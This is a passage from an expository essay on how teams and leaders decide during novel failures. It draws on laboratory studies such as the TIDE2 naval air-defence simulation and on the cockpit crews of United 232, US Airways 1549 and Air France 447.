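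Stasser and Titus chose the student president problem because no one could prove any answer correct. Groups behave differently when they can recognise a right answer once somebody says it. *Decision Making in Teams*, by Ilgen, Major and colleagues, describes a 1975 study by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues in which teams of two to five people took a difficult vocabulary test. Once one member proposed the correct answer, the team typically agreed on it.

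A novel failure can resemble either problem, and the leader may be able to change which one it resembles. Whether a tank is leaking is a matter of opinion while five people sit at a panel, but it becomes much more like a vocabulary question when one of them checks the tank with a gas detector. An engineer who was the only one to smell solvent then doesn't have to win an argument against four colleagues.

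Having a leader might help a group to find a hidden profile. In *Group dynamics findings from coordination in problem solving and decision making meetings* (2012), groups working on a hidden profile chose no leader, one leader or two, and those with one did best. But the groups picked their own leaders, so groups that were working well may have found it easier to agree on a single leader.

### Advisers who know different things and a leader who decides

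In the early 1990s, researchers at Michigan State University built a computer simulation of a naval air-defence team to study consultative command directly. The US Navy's research office paid for it. One reason for the interest was that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had mistaken an Iranian airliner for a hostile military aircraft in 1988 and shot it down.

*Team Interactive Decision Exercise for Teams Incorporating Distributed Expertise (TIDE2)* (Hollenbeck, Sego and colleagues, 1991) describes an exercise in which four people at linked computers guard the airspace around a group of warships. One leads the team as the commanding officer of an aircraft carrier. The others play a cruiser, a reconnaissance plane and a coastal air-defence station. When an aircraft appears, they must decide how threatening it is before a countdown ends, and the computer starts to beep when 30 seconds remain.

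The aircraft has nine characteristics, including its speed, altitude, direction, range and a radio signal that helps to distinguish military from civilian aircraft. Each characteristic is rated 0, 1 or 2 for threat. The total threat runs from 0 to 20 and is twice the radio signal's rating plus four products, each of two other ratings multiplied together. One of the products is speed times direction. For a very fast aircraft (2), this product is 0 on a harmless heading (0) and 4 on a dangerous one (2), so somebody who knows only the speed can't tell whether it adds to the threat.

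No member can assess an aircraft alone, because each can measure only some of its characteristics and has memorised only one of the four rules for combining them. Only two of the four people can measure the radio signal. Team members can ask one another for measurements and send text messages of up to 60 characters. The three subordinates then recommend one of seven responses, which range from ignoring the aircraft through warning it to defending the ships against it. The leader can disregard their advice or decide before receiving it. If the leader fails to decide in time, the computer treats this as a decision to ignore the aircraft.

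The leader can measure relatively little, but is the team's expert on what everyone else knows. The simulation models a novel failure well in one respect, because the person in charge depends on the others for most of the evidence.

Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995), in *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, proposed that three things determine how accurate such a team is:

- *Team informity* is how much of the relevant information the members actually have when they make their judgements.
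- *Staff validity* is how well the subordinates' recommendations predict the correct decision.
- *Hierarchical sensitivity* is how well the leader weights each subordinate's recommendation.

The last of these applies the idea of optimal weights to a leader who can't see anyone's true accuracy and has to learn it. To estimate it after the team has dealt with many aircraft, researchers use regression to work out which weights on the subordinates' advice would have best predicted the correct decisions, and which weights the leader's decisions imply. They then compare the two sets.

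Suppose we number the seven responses from 1 (ignore) to 7 (defend), and the best weights are 0.6 for the cruiser's advice, 0.3 for the plane's and 0.1 for the coastal station's. The leader in effect uses weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, perhaps because the person at the coastal station sounds confident. An aircraft appears, and the three recommend 6, 5 and 2. The best weights give 5.3, which means getting the weapons ready. The leader's weights, applied to the same advice, give 3.4, which means continuing to monitor the aircraft.

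The 1995 paper tested the theory in two studies with 492 students. A follow-up, *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998), studied 380 people in 95 four-person teams on the naval task. The theory's factors accounted for over half the variation in performance between teams. Feedback about these factors also improved performance, which suggests that teams can learn to share information and weigh advice better.

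"Over half" is a large share for research on teams, but some of it was probably inevitable, because a team's decisions will usually be right, almost by definition, if the advisers are usually right and the leader combines their advice well. The theory is more useful for finding out why a team went wrong, since a team that failed to collect information needs a different remedy from one whose leader ignored the best adviser. Researchers disagree about the best set of factors. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* would reduce them to two, the accuracy of the members and the leader's weighting of their advice, but its test used computer-simulated teams instead of people.

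Leaders need repetition to learn how much weight to give each adviser. In the naval task, the computer shows the team's decision and the correct one after every aircraft, so the leader can gradually learn whom to trust. A leader facing a novel failure gets no such practice, and the person who is most reliable on routine problems may know nothing useful.

The leader can still ask each adviser how they know. "I tested that sensor this morning" deserves more weight than "it's usually the sensor", whoever says it. Most of the information in the simulation was numbers that team members measured or passed on, so the simulation offers little evidence on how well leaders make this distinction.

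### Leaders who feel powerful

A leader can weigh only the advice that people give her. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, a 2013 paper by Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick, reports three studies of how a leader's sense of power affects what teammates say. To make some participants feel powerful, the researchers asked them to recall a time when they had power over someone else. When formal leaders felt more powerful, they talked more, the rest of the team communicated less openly, and the team performed worse.

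Feeling powerful did this harm only when the person was also the formal leader. Team members let a formal leader talk more because they think a leader is entitled to. They didn't give way to someone who felt powerful but had no title, so that person could not dominate them as a leader could. The harm also largely disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone on the team had something to contribute, which would be an easy remedy if it also works outside the laboratory.

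If five people have ten minutes to discuss the tank and the senior engineer talks for six of them, the other four have one minute each. That split would be justified only if she were the best-informed person in the room, and in a hidden profile she isn't. The effect reported in the paper on leaders' power needs independent replication before anyone relies on its size. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in four of her other papers, which she denies.

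### Whether stress closes leaders' ears

Many people expect leaders to listen less in an emergency. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton made an influential case for this view in their 1981 paper *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations, and argued that all three become rigid under threat, taking in less information, falling back on familiar responses, and concentrating control in fewer hands at the top. They thought this might serve an organisation well when the threat was familiar and the response well learned, but could be disastrous when the situation had changed and called for something new. If they are right, teams will tend to centralise authority even in novel failures, where the leader's experience is least useful.

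James Driskell and Eduardo Salas tested part of this claim in a 1991 experiment, *Group Decision Making Under Stress*. They compared how far people of higher and lower status changed their judgements in response to a partner, with and without stress. Under stress, subordinates became more willing to accept what others told them, as expected, but so did leaders. The theory of centralised authority seems to predict that stress would make leaders less open to their subordinates' input.

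These findings conflict less than they appear to, because authority to decide is different from willingness to listen. A frightened team might adopt consultative command, in which the leader makes every decision but asks everyone for help. The experiment is evidence against the idea that leaders under stress stop listening, but it doesn't refute the idea that decisions move upwards. It also measured how people respond to information they have already received. A leader who is willing to change her mind may still hear nothing because her subordinates are busy or afraid to interrupt.

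Subordinates' greater openness could even be harmful. If the senior engineer announces under stress that the sensor is faulty, she may be more willing than usual to listen to her colleagues, but they may also be quicker to agree and less willing to contradict her. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than usual that she is right.

Stress may also make the advice itself worse. Sego (1994), in *Role Formation Within Hierarchical Decision Making Teams With Distributed Expertise*, studied 240 people in four-person teams on the naval simulation and found that people under more stress made less accurate decisions. The experiment didn't randomly assign stress, so some people may have felt stressed because they were doing badly. It also assigned some people to three of the team's jobs and others to only one, and those who worked in three were less accurate. Rotation might teach people what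 their colleagues know, but in a short experiment it also leaves less time to master any one job.

### The average effect of hierarchy

If leaders can both coordinate a team and silence it, hierarchy could either help or harm the team's performance overall. *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Lindred Greer and colleagues, combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. On average, teams with more hierarchy performed slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.08.

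This average effect is too small, by itself, to justify reorganising a control room. A correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. If hierarchy and performance both follow bell curves, a team with more hierarchy than most has about a 47% chance of outperforming the typical team, compared with 50% if hierarchy made no difference.

Hierarchy did more harm in teams whose membership changed often, whose members had different skills, or whose members could move up or down in rank. Greer and colleagues attribute this to conflict, since all three conditions give members more reason to compete over status or to disagree. They found no support for the idea that hierarchy helps by improving coordination. Neither the complexity of the task nor how much members depended on one another reliably changed hierarchy's effect.

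The finding about different skills is worrying for teams that run complex systems, because these teams consist largely of specialists. But their ranks are usually much more settled than in many of the workplaces researchers study. A first officer, for example, can't become captain halfway through a flight by winning an argument. "Hierarchy" in this research means differences in power or status between members, which is broader than having one person make the final decision. A team can have a single decision-maker and very little difference in status, as many airlines have tried to arrange.

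A major failure often involves several teams at once, such as the night shift, the maintenance department and engineers at head office. Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems*, observe that research on multiteam systems has generally assumed a central leadership team should direct the others. They argue that hierarchy both helps and hinders these systems. An arrangement that works for five people around a panel might therefore fail when those with the missing facts belong to another team.

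### How close the experiments come to a novel failure

Almost none of these experiments presented a team with a novel failure. Each aircraft was new to the players in the naval simulation, but they had memorised the rules for assessing it, and the seven permitted responses were on the screen. The students choosing a president had a complete list of candidates. The participants didn't have to invent a diagnosis. One practical reason for such designs is that researchers can't score a team's accuracy unless they know the right answer in advance.

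The information in the tasks was also unusually tidy. In the 1985 experiment, some of the scattered facts were unimportant, but none was false, and the complete set favoured A. In the plant, someone might also report a flickering light, a strange noise from a pump and a rumour about last week's maintenance, and the senior engineer would have to work out which of these mattered. Sharing everything probably helps less in such cases, and a leader who can sort through the reports is more valuable.

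Most participants were students who worked together for about an hour and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Professionals might share information better because they know one another's jobs. They might also defer more, because a real superior can affect their careers in a way that a student playing a carrier commander can't. The laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate these effects in a working crew, and it is hard to guess which.

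Researchers could study novelty more directly with the existing naval program, which Hollenbeck and colleagues designed so that experimenters can change how much each aircraft characteristic counts towards the threat. They could train a team on one set of rules and then, without telling the team, introduce aircraft that follow another. A leader who had learned whom to trust would begin to make mistakes. Researchers could measure how long she took to notice, and whether teams recovered faster when she kept deciding alone or when she asked the others what they were seeing.

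## United Airlines 232: shared problem-solving under a captain's command

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago, with 296 people on board, 11 of them crew, when the engine in its tail burst. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the disk that held the engine's fan blades broke apart after cracking at a flaw dating from its manufacture. The aircraft could have kept flying on its two wing engines, but the debris disabled all three of its hydraulic systems.

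A DC-10 pilot needs hydraulic pressure to move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft, because no cables run from the cockpit controls to the wings and tail. The designers provided three independent hydraulic systems, any one of which would have been enough. Haynes (1991), the flight's captain, recalled that they put the odds of losing all three at one in a billion. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator all thought this too unlikely to need a procedure. In the nearest exercise that crews practised, one of the three systems still worked, so the loss of all three was a novel failure.

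The pilots could still use the throttles of the two wing engines. If the left engine pushes harder than the right, the nose swings right, and the aircraft banks and starts to turn that way. Height was much harder to control. An aircraft tends to return to the speed for which its tail is set, and after a disturbance it pitches slowly up and down around that speed. On this flight, it did so about once a minute. To reduce this motion, the pilots had to add power when the nose dropped and the aircraft sped up, and cut power when the nose rose and it slowed down, which goes against a pilot's instincts. They also had to keep the two engines at different settings, because the damaged aircraft rolled right when the settings were equal. A manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

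The crew kept the aircraft in the air for 44 minutes after the engine burst:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:16 | The tail engine bursts |
| 15:20 | The crew ask air traffic control for help and for the nearest airport |
| 15:27 | The flight engineer reaches United's maintenance centre in San Francisco |
| 15:29 | An off-duty training captain enters the cockpit |
| 15:34 | The captain decides to try to land at Sioux City, Iowa |
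| 15:42 | The flight engineer goes to the cabin to look at the tail |
| 15:48 | The captain tells the engineer to stop talking to maintenance, and the crew lower the landing gear |
| 15:58 | The captain reports the runway in sight |
| 16:00 | The aircraft hits the ground |

It touched down right wing first at about 215 knots, some 75 knots faster than usual, then broke apart and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived and 112 died. (The official report lists 111 deaths, because it counts a passenger who died 31 days later as seriously injured.)

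Investigators later programmed a simulator to behave like the damaged aircraft and asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to land it. The pilots could control speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped and that no crew could have landed this aircraft successfully on a runway. However the crew organised themselves, then, the most they could do was give more people a chance of surviving.

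### Who did what

First officer William Records was flying on autopilot when the engine burst. Captain Al Haynes and the flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, began the checklist for shutting down an engine, and Dvorak noticed as they worked through it that the hydraulic gauges read zero. About 14 seconds after the engine burst, Records said he couldn't control the aircraft. Haynes took over and found he couldn't either. The aircraft had banked to 38 degrees and was still rolling when the pilots closed the left throttle and pushed the right one fully forward. The right wing slowly came up.

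Haynes wrote that he had no idea how the crew thought of using the throttles to control the plane. This discovery, the most important of the flight, came within seconds from the people at the controls, who had no time for discussion. The crew's teamwork mattered over the next half hour, as they learned to use the throttles well enough to reach an airport.

The fourth man in the cockpit was Dennis Fitch, the off-duty training captain, who was travelling as a passenger and had sent word that he could help. In *CRM in the Cockpit*, Simon Cookson divided the transcript of the last 33 and a half minutes into 478 turns, each consisting of what one person says before someone else speaks. The table combines his counts with the crew's experience on this type of aircraft.

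| Crew member | Hours on the DC-10 | Share of all turns | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, captain | 7,190 | 36.8% | Flew, made the decisions, briefed the controller and cabin crew |
| Fitch, training captain | 2,987 | 17.2% | Looked at the wings, worked the throttles |
| Records, first officer | 665 | 14.4% | Flew, shared the radio with Haynes |
| Dvorak, flight engineer | 33 | 9.8% | Spoke to maintenance, looked at the tail |

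The air traffic controller at Sioux City accounted for another 12.6%. Haynes took nearly half of the turns among the four men in the cockpit. In the laboratory studies of powerful leaders, that would be a bad sign, but turn counts don't show whether a captain is asking for ideas or lecturing. They also understate Dvorak's contribution, since he spoke rarely but at length. One of his messages to maintenance was the longest turn in the transcript.

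Records took over the radio from Haynes 14 times, usually by answering the controller when Haynes was busy. Once, Haynes was addressing the passengers, and Records was flying without his help while also talking to the controller. Nobody seems to have arranged these handovers beforehand. Cookson notes that swapping roles so freely could easily have led the pilots to neglect a task or miss a message, but thinks it worked here because it let them keep talking to the controller without interrupting the flying.

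Haynes invited Fitch in because he hoped an instructor would know something the crew didn't. Fitch looked at the instruments and knew no more than the crew did. His ideas were a slight hindrance at first, because he was about 15 minutes behind and suggested things they had already tried.

Fitch was far more useful for working the throttles than for adding another opinion. Haynes and Records had both been pulling on the control yokes and letting go briefly to move the throttles. The tail engine's throttle had jammed between the other two, so neither pilot could easily move those two together. Fitch stood between the pilots with a throttle in each hand and made the adjustments they called for. He improved the flying mainly by relieving two overloaded people of a task.

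The yokes, however, had no effect. The flight recorder shows no powered movement of the control surfaces after roughly the first minute. In *The Crash of United Flight 232* (1991), a talk at a NASA research centre, Haynes admitted that the crew were fairly sure of this but kept pulling on the yokes, partly because everyone had taught them that a DC-10 could not lose all its hydraulics. Half an hour after the failure, they mistakenly told the controller that they had the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose, "pretty much under control". This was a common-cause error, and adding a fourth pilot with the same training did not correct it.

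The four experienced crew members also misremembered the same event, so their agreement did not make their account of it more reliable. When investigators asked why they had made a left turn, all four men swore that they had never made one. After the radar track showed that they had, they remembered steering around a cloud.

### Two discussions of the landing gear

At about 15:47 Haynes asked whether anybody had ideas about the landing gear, which the crew couldn't lower in the usual way. Fitch suggested the alternative lever, which releases the gear so that it falls under its own weight. He asked whether the gear doors were open, and Haynes said yes. Then Records remarked that they would have trouble stopping. This was true and important, but the crew then spent six conversational turns on the brakes and made no decision about the gear.

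About a minute later Haynes asked again. Fitch began, "I would suggest", but Haynes, apparently interrupting him, asked whether they should let the gear fall free. Records agreed, and Haynes said, "Put it down."

Fitch suggested the option in the first conversation, and Haynes chose it in the second without taking a vote or waiting for a consensus. Haynes's first question was open, which was a good way to find out what the others knew, but it gave nobody the job of ending the discussion. His second question named a single option, so the others could answer in a word.

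Cookson, in *CRM in the Cockpit*, treats both exchanges as examples of a captain who was open to suggestions. The second could also show a leader cutting off his best adviser. Interrupting was probably safe, since Fitch had explained the option a minute earlier. But if Fitch had been about to warn against it, the crew might not have heard the warning in time. The transcript leaves out the talk that followed, so we can't tell whether anyone objected before the gear came down.

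The landing gear was also one of the flight's more familiar problems, because a procedure for lowering it without hydraulics already existed and the crew had to decide when to use it. The exchanges are therefore better evidence of how a captain can end a discussion than of how a team solves a problem with no known answer.

At another point the crew debated whether to lower the flaps, the panels that let an aircraft fly more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Cockpit Transcript Details Last Minutes of DC-10* quotes Haynes as replying, "Hell, let's do it," since things could hardly get worse. The flaps, which also need hydraulic pressure, did not move.

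### When to stop asking

By his own account, Haynes had run out of ideas within about 20 seconds. He told Dvorak to call the maintenance centre in case its specialists knew something that the crew didn't. The specialists had computers and the aircraft's records, but at first they could hardly believe Dvorak. He kept telling them that all three hydraulic systems had failed, and they kept asking about the ones they assumed were still working. Once they accepted the facts, they suggested only things that the crew had already done or couldn't do without hydraulics.

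At 15:45 maintenance reported that a group of engineers was assembling to help. About three minutes later Haynes told Dvorak to "forget them", sign off and come back to help in the cockpit. By then Dvorak and the airline's ground staff had exchanged most of their 48 turns of talk, a tenth of the transcript, without producing any advice that helped with the flying.

Like the team at the chemical plant, Haynes had to decide whether to wait for another opinion. More experts were about to join the call, and one of them might have had an idea. But it was reasonable to stop, because about 20 minutes of calls had yielded nothing, the landing was some 12 minutes away, and the calls occupied one of the four people in the cockpit. Stopping at 15:30 might have been a mistake, because nobody yet knew how little the specialists could offer.

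The calls did help in an unintended way, because United's dispatchers in Chicago were listening and learned where the aircraft was heading without having to ask. The airline loaded another aircraft with staff and emergency supplies, and some of the staff reached the hospital before Haynes had a room there.

Narrowing the conversation was also risky. At 15:54 a dispatcher asked whether the crew could land at Lincoln, Nebraska, on behalf of airline managers who were worried about crosswinds and wanted a longer runway. Nobody in the cockpit replied. The question would have deserved discussion half an hour earlier, but the NTSB found that it came too late to change the crew's decision. By then the aircraft was close to Sioux City and had great difficulty turning left.

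Cookson's account suggests that the change at 15:48 went beyond one radio call. The crew shared information about the damage ten times, all in the first two-thirds of the transcript. After that, the four men concentrated on landing and talked mainly to one another and the controller. Haynes consulted widely while the crew were working out what was wrong, then limited the number of people talking when they had to act.

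### A skill twenty minutes old

Shortly before landing, Haynes told Fitch to sit down and strap himself in. Dvorak, who could reach the throttles from his seat, took them over. This made sense by rank and role, since Dvorak belonged to the crew and Fitch was a passenger. But Fitch had been steering with the throttles for about 20 minutes and had a feel for them, and he kept having to correct Dvorak's adjustments. Dvorak suggested that Fitch take the throttles back, and the two men exchanged seats.

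This is a small example of *deference to expertise*, passing a decision to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Nobody knew how to fly a DC-10 this way when the engine burst. Half an hour later one man knew more than the rest, and the crew member with the least DC-10 experience pointed this out. If a novel failure lasts long enough, someone on the team can become an expert in it, and the leader may need to reassign the tasks given out at the start.

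The same skill later led Fitch to disobey the captain. At 15:59:58 Haynes called for him to close the throttles, as pilots normally do just before touching down. Fitch refused, because only the difference in thrust between the two engines was steering the aircraft. He later believed that he had added power just before impact. Haynes and Records had both called for less power, so a vote among the three of them would have gone against Fitch.

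Nobody can say whether Fitch was right. The aircraft hit the ground 18 seconds after Haynes's order, and a change in thrust needed 20 to 40 seconds to take full effect, so the damage may already have been unavoidable. But the exchange shows that even just before the crash, Fitch could contradict the captain within three seconds and give a reason.

### Haynes's explanation, and a second crew

The four men had 103 years of flying experience between them, but Haynes pointed out that they had not spent one minute of it flying an aircraft this way. In his NASA talk, he said they certainly would not have made it if he had not let everybody contribute. He compared the cockpit conversation to a scene in the film *Marty* in which a group of friends keep asking one another what to do on a Saturday night and none of them knows.

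Haynes's modesty makes the crew sound more leaderless than they were. He chose the airport, sent Fitch to look at the wings, gave him the throttles, ended the call to maintenance and decided when to lower the gear. When the controller pointed out that the aircraft was lined up with a closed runway, Haynes chose to continue instead of attempting another turn. The others supplied observations, options and labour. United's training had aimed at this kind of consultative command.

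Haynes gave the training much of the credit. In one exercise, he played a first officer whose captain was determined to take off into a thunderstorm, while the flight engineer went along with anything the captain wanted. The only way Haynes could find to stop him was to stand on the brakes. The exercise let a senior pilot experience the authority gradient as a subordinate, and it may have made him more careful about asking for other people's views, though we have only his word that the training helped.

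The crew of another damaged United airliner described their training in similar terms. Flight 811, a Boeing 747 flying from Honolulu to Sydney, lost a cargo door and then both engines on its right side, and its flaps and hydraulics were damaged. It was too heavy to hold its height on the remaining engines, but the crew got it back to Honolulu. *Microcoding of communications in accident investigation* (Predmore, 1991), part of a NASA and University of Texas project, examined how a catastrophe changes the way a crew interact by analysing what the crews of Flights 811 and 232 said. Both captains said CRM training had made a significant contribution.

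Flight 811 involved a different crew and a different kind of damage, so the favourable view of CRM does not rest on Haynes alone. But both captains worked for the airline with the most thorough early CRM programme, and both became well known because their flights ended better than people expected. Crews who consulted one another just as freely without benefit would be less likely to be studied this way. By coding what a crew said, researchers can learn how its members worked together, but not what would have happened if they had worked differently.

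### Luck, acquaintance and a common language

Haynes listed five reasons why so many people survived, and he put luck first. The aircraft was over flat farmland in daylight and good weather. One year later to the day, a large thunderstorm was over the airport, and he thought no crew could have brought the damaged aircraft through it. The hospitals in Sioux City had twice their usual staff because they were changing shifts. It was also the one day of the month when the local Air National Guard unit was on duty, with 285 trained people at the airport. In 1987 the emergency services had rehearsed the crash of a wide-bodied airliner on the same closed runway.

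Much of this affected how many people survived the crash but had little to do with how the crew made decisions, so the number of survivors, 184, is a poor measure of their teamwork. Reaching the airport at all is a better measure, but luck played a part in that too. The investigators who ran the simulator trials described a landing at a chosen point and speed as "a highly random event", so the better-organised of two crews might still have come down in a worse position or missed the airport.

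Haynes, Records and Dvorak were also used to working together. They were on the third day of a four-day trip and had flown together six times in the previous 90 days. This fits the laboratory finding that people who know each other are better at sharing facts that only one of them knows. Fitch was a stranger, and he and Haynes didn't introduce themselves until about 15:38, nearly ten minutes after Fitch entered the cockpit. Fitch promised they would have a beer when it was over. Haynes said he didn't drink but would certainly have one, then went back to giving instructions about the turn.

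*CRM in the Cockpit* proposes that such joking may have relieved tension and helped a newcomer to fit in. Cookson contrasts it with Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, whose crew joked and chatted as they taxied for take-off at Dallas in 1988. They forgot to set the flaps and slats, and 14 people died. Unlike the Delta crew, Haynes returned to the task after each joke, so an airline could do harm if it taught pilots to copy his humour but not this discipline.

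The crew also relied on the controller to interpret what they said. Haynes and Records largely abandoned the standard phraseology that pilots and controllers use in routine flying. In the first recorded exchange, Haynes told the controller that the aircraft could make only left turns, then that it could make only right turns. The controller worked out which he meant and repeated it back. Everyone involved spoke English as a first language, the same controller handled the flight throughout the recording, and the crew had the radio frequency to themselves. On American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali in 1995, the Colombian controller thought the crew's request made no sense. He said later that he would have questioned them about it if they had spoken Spanish. Informal speech saved Haynes effort, but another controller could have misunderstood him and directed the aircraft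 the wrong way.

The NTSB gives CRM one sentence in its official report, taking the pilots' interaction during the emergency as an indication of the training's value. Most of the report concerns the broken disk and how the manufacturer and airline had inspected it. The investigators did not test the claim about CRM. They came close when they had several crews fly the same failure in the simulator, but their aim was to find out whether anybody could learn to land the aircraft. They were not comparing ways of making decisions, and no crew faced the failure under a captain who consulted nobody.

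The evidence is also thinnest for the period that matters most. The voice recording begins at 15:26:42, more than ten minutes after the engine burst, so it doesn't include the discovery that the throttles could steer the aircraft. For those minutes we depend on the flight recorder and on the memories of Haynes, Records and Dvorak, who were all certain at first that they had never turned left. The transcript of the recording has six gaps, and Cookson had no audio, so he couldn't judge tone, pauses or overlapping speech.

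With those limits, Flight 232 is good evidence that a captain can share nearly every part of a novel problem and still command the aircraft, but weak evidence that the sharing saved lives. The crew also needed time to share the problem. If the engine had burst just after take-off, Haynes could not have invited Fitch in, sent two people to look at the damage or spent 20 minutes finding out that maintenance couldn't help.

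## US Airways 1549 and Air France 447: little time, and unclear command

The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had far less time than the 44 minutes available to the crew of Flight 232. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 had just taken off from LaGuardia Airport in New York with 155 people on board when it hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the aircraft came down on the Hudson River 212 seconds later. Everyone survived, but five people were seriously injured.

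The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, was the *pilot flying*, who handles the controls. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, was the *pilot monitoring*, who watches the flight path, the systems and the other pilot. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The crew notice the engines slowing down |
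| 10 | The captain starts the auxiliary power unit, a small generator |
| 12 | The captain takes the controls, saying "my aircraft" |
| 17 | He calls for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | He tells the controller that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 54 | He turns down a LaGuardia runway and says they may end up in the Hudson |
| 95 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
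| 120 | He tells the passengers to brace for impact |
| 137 | He tells the controller that they will be in the Hudson |
| 153 | The first officer reports that the engines have not restarted, and the captain calls for flaps |
| About 190 | The captain asks the first officer, "got any ideas?" |
| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

After the captain took over, he flew, spoke to the controller and looked for somewhere to land, while the first officer tried to restart the engines. The captain had 4,765 hours on the A320. The first officer had flown more than 15,000 hours in all, but only 37 on the A320. However, he had finished his A320 training two weeks earlier, so he knew at once which checklist applied and where to find it, and he already had it out when the captain asked for it. The division of work therefore suited each man's experience, whether or not the captain planned it.

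The two pilots had first met on this four-day trip, and they barely discussed what to do. The captain said afterwards that they had no time to talk through every part of the decision, so they had to listen to and watch each other. They could do this because the diagnosis was easy. The captain had seen the birds, and both men could see the engines slowing. Nobody had unshared information that would have changed their assessment. Knowing how badly the engines were damaged might have changed it, but neither pilot could find that out.

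The captain did consider options from outside the cockpit, so his command was still consultative, but the consultation was minimal. The controller offered him three runways at LaGuardia, then one at Teterboro after he asked about it, and he turned each down in a few words.

About 20 seconds before touchdown, the captain of Flight 1549 asked his first officer whether he had any ideas, and the first officer replied, "actually not". The NTSB praised the captain for using his first officer as a resource. The question was sensible and took almost no time, but the crew had already settled on the river and the flap setting, so few suggestions could still have helped. The exchange is better evidence of the captain's habits than of how the crew solved the problem.

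Giving so much of the work to one person had a drawback. Helmreich had warned in 1979 against a captain flying and making the main decisions at the same time, and this captain had to do both. He thought he had kept a safe speed, but over the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum its systems recommended. This made it harder to slow the descent before touchdown and contributed to the fuselage damage. The NTSB attributed the error partly to workload and stress. The automatic low-speed warning probably didn't sound because warnings about the ground took priority over it.

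### What a 35-second delay cost

To find out whether Flight 1549 could have reached a runway, the investigators had pilots simulate the failure in Toulouse, France, in April 2009, beginning just before the engines lost thrust. In 15 usable runs the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, and in 8 they landed successfully. They succeeded in five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro.

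These pilots knew from a full briefing what was about to happen, whereas a real crew has to recognise the failure, find out how bad it is and choose a response. To allow for this, the investigators also had a pilot attempt runway 13 after a 35-second delay, and that attempt failed. The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river had offered the best chance of survival.

One delayed run is weak evidence, because even pilots who turned at once failed to reach runway 13 in two of seven attempts. But the recorded flight supports the same conclusion. The aircraft fell from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in the 40 seconds after its highest point. Some of that height went into regaining speed, but a pilot who waited would still have had much less height left to reach a runway.

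The 35 seconds represented the time any crew would need to understand the situation and decide what to do, without any discussion. Even a captain who consulted nobody would therefore probably have lost the chance to return, and asking for opinions first would have made that loss more likely. Half a minute may have removed nearly all of the chance of reaching a runway, a far greater loss than a vote could justify at the chemical plant.

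The captain explained that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had fallen short there would have been nowhere else to land. The river remained available for longer, and by heading for it he could keep asking about Teterboro for more than a minute after he first mentioned the Hudson. When there is no time to compare options properly, a leader can sometimes choose the one that leaves others open a little longer.

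Neither the trials, which tested where to land, nor the survival of all 155 people can show that one person decides better than two. In *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*, Rosenkrans (2010) notes that the official report supported the public's intuition that fortunate circumstances had helped. These included daylight and nearby ferries.

### How much of it was new

The failure was only partly novel. The airline had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has many minutes to restart an engine. It was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it. One step required a speed of 300 knots, to help the airflow turn the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover. The crew never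 reached the part of the checklist about landing on water.

Training had the same gap. The airline's simulator exercise began at 25,000 feet and always ended with the pilots restarting an engine. They learned about ditching only in a classroom. None of the other A320 operators that the investigators contacted trained pilots for losing both engines at low altitude.

Other parts of the emergency were familiar. Both pilots had practised handing over the controls, dividing the work and running a checklist while the other person flew. The captain credited his training with helping him control the aircraft first and then manage the situation. Although nobody had practised the whole event, this practice let the crew organise themselves without having to discuss how.

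The captain also departed from the written order, and his general knowledge of the aircraft proved more useful than the procedure. He started the auxiliary power unit within ten seconds, although this step was in a late part of the checklist that the crew never reached. Starting it kept the electrical supply going and preserved the automatic protection against a *stall*, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

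### Air France 447: a fault that lasted about a minute

Less than five months later, on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had 263 seconds between the first warning and the impact, 51 seconds more than the crew of Flight 1549 had. They also began at 35,000 feet with both engines working.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, begins its account with Air France 447's speed sensors, called pitot probes, which are forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the three airspeed readings no longer matched. Having several probes gave little protection, because the same ice affected them all.

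The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The loss of correct speed readings was alarming but temporary, lasting 29 seconds on the left display, 54 on the standby display and at most 61 on the right. The procedure was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust until the readings returned. The BEA notes that the aircraft would have stayed practically level if the pilot had not moved the stick forwards or back.

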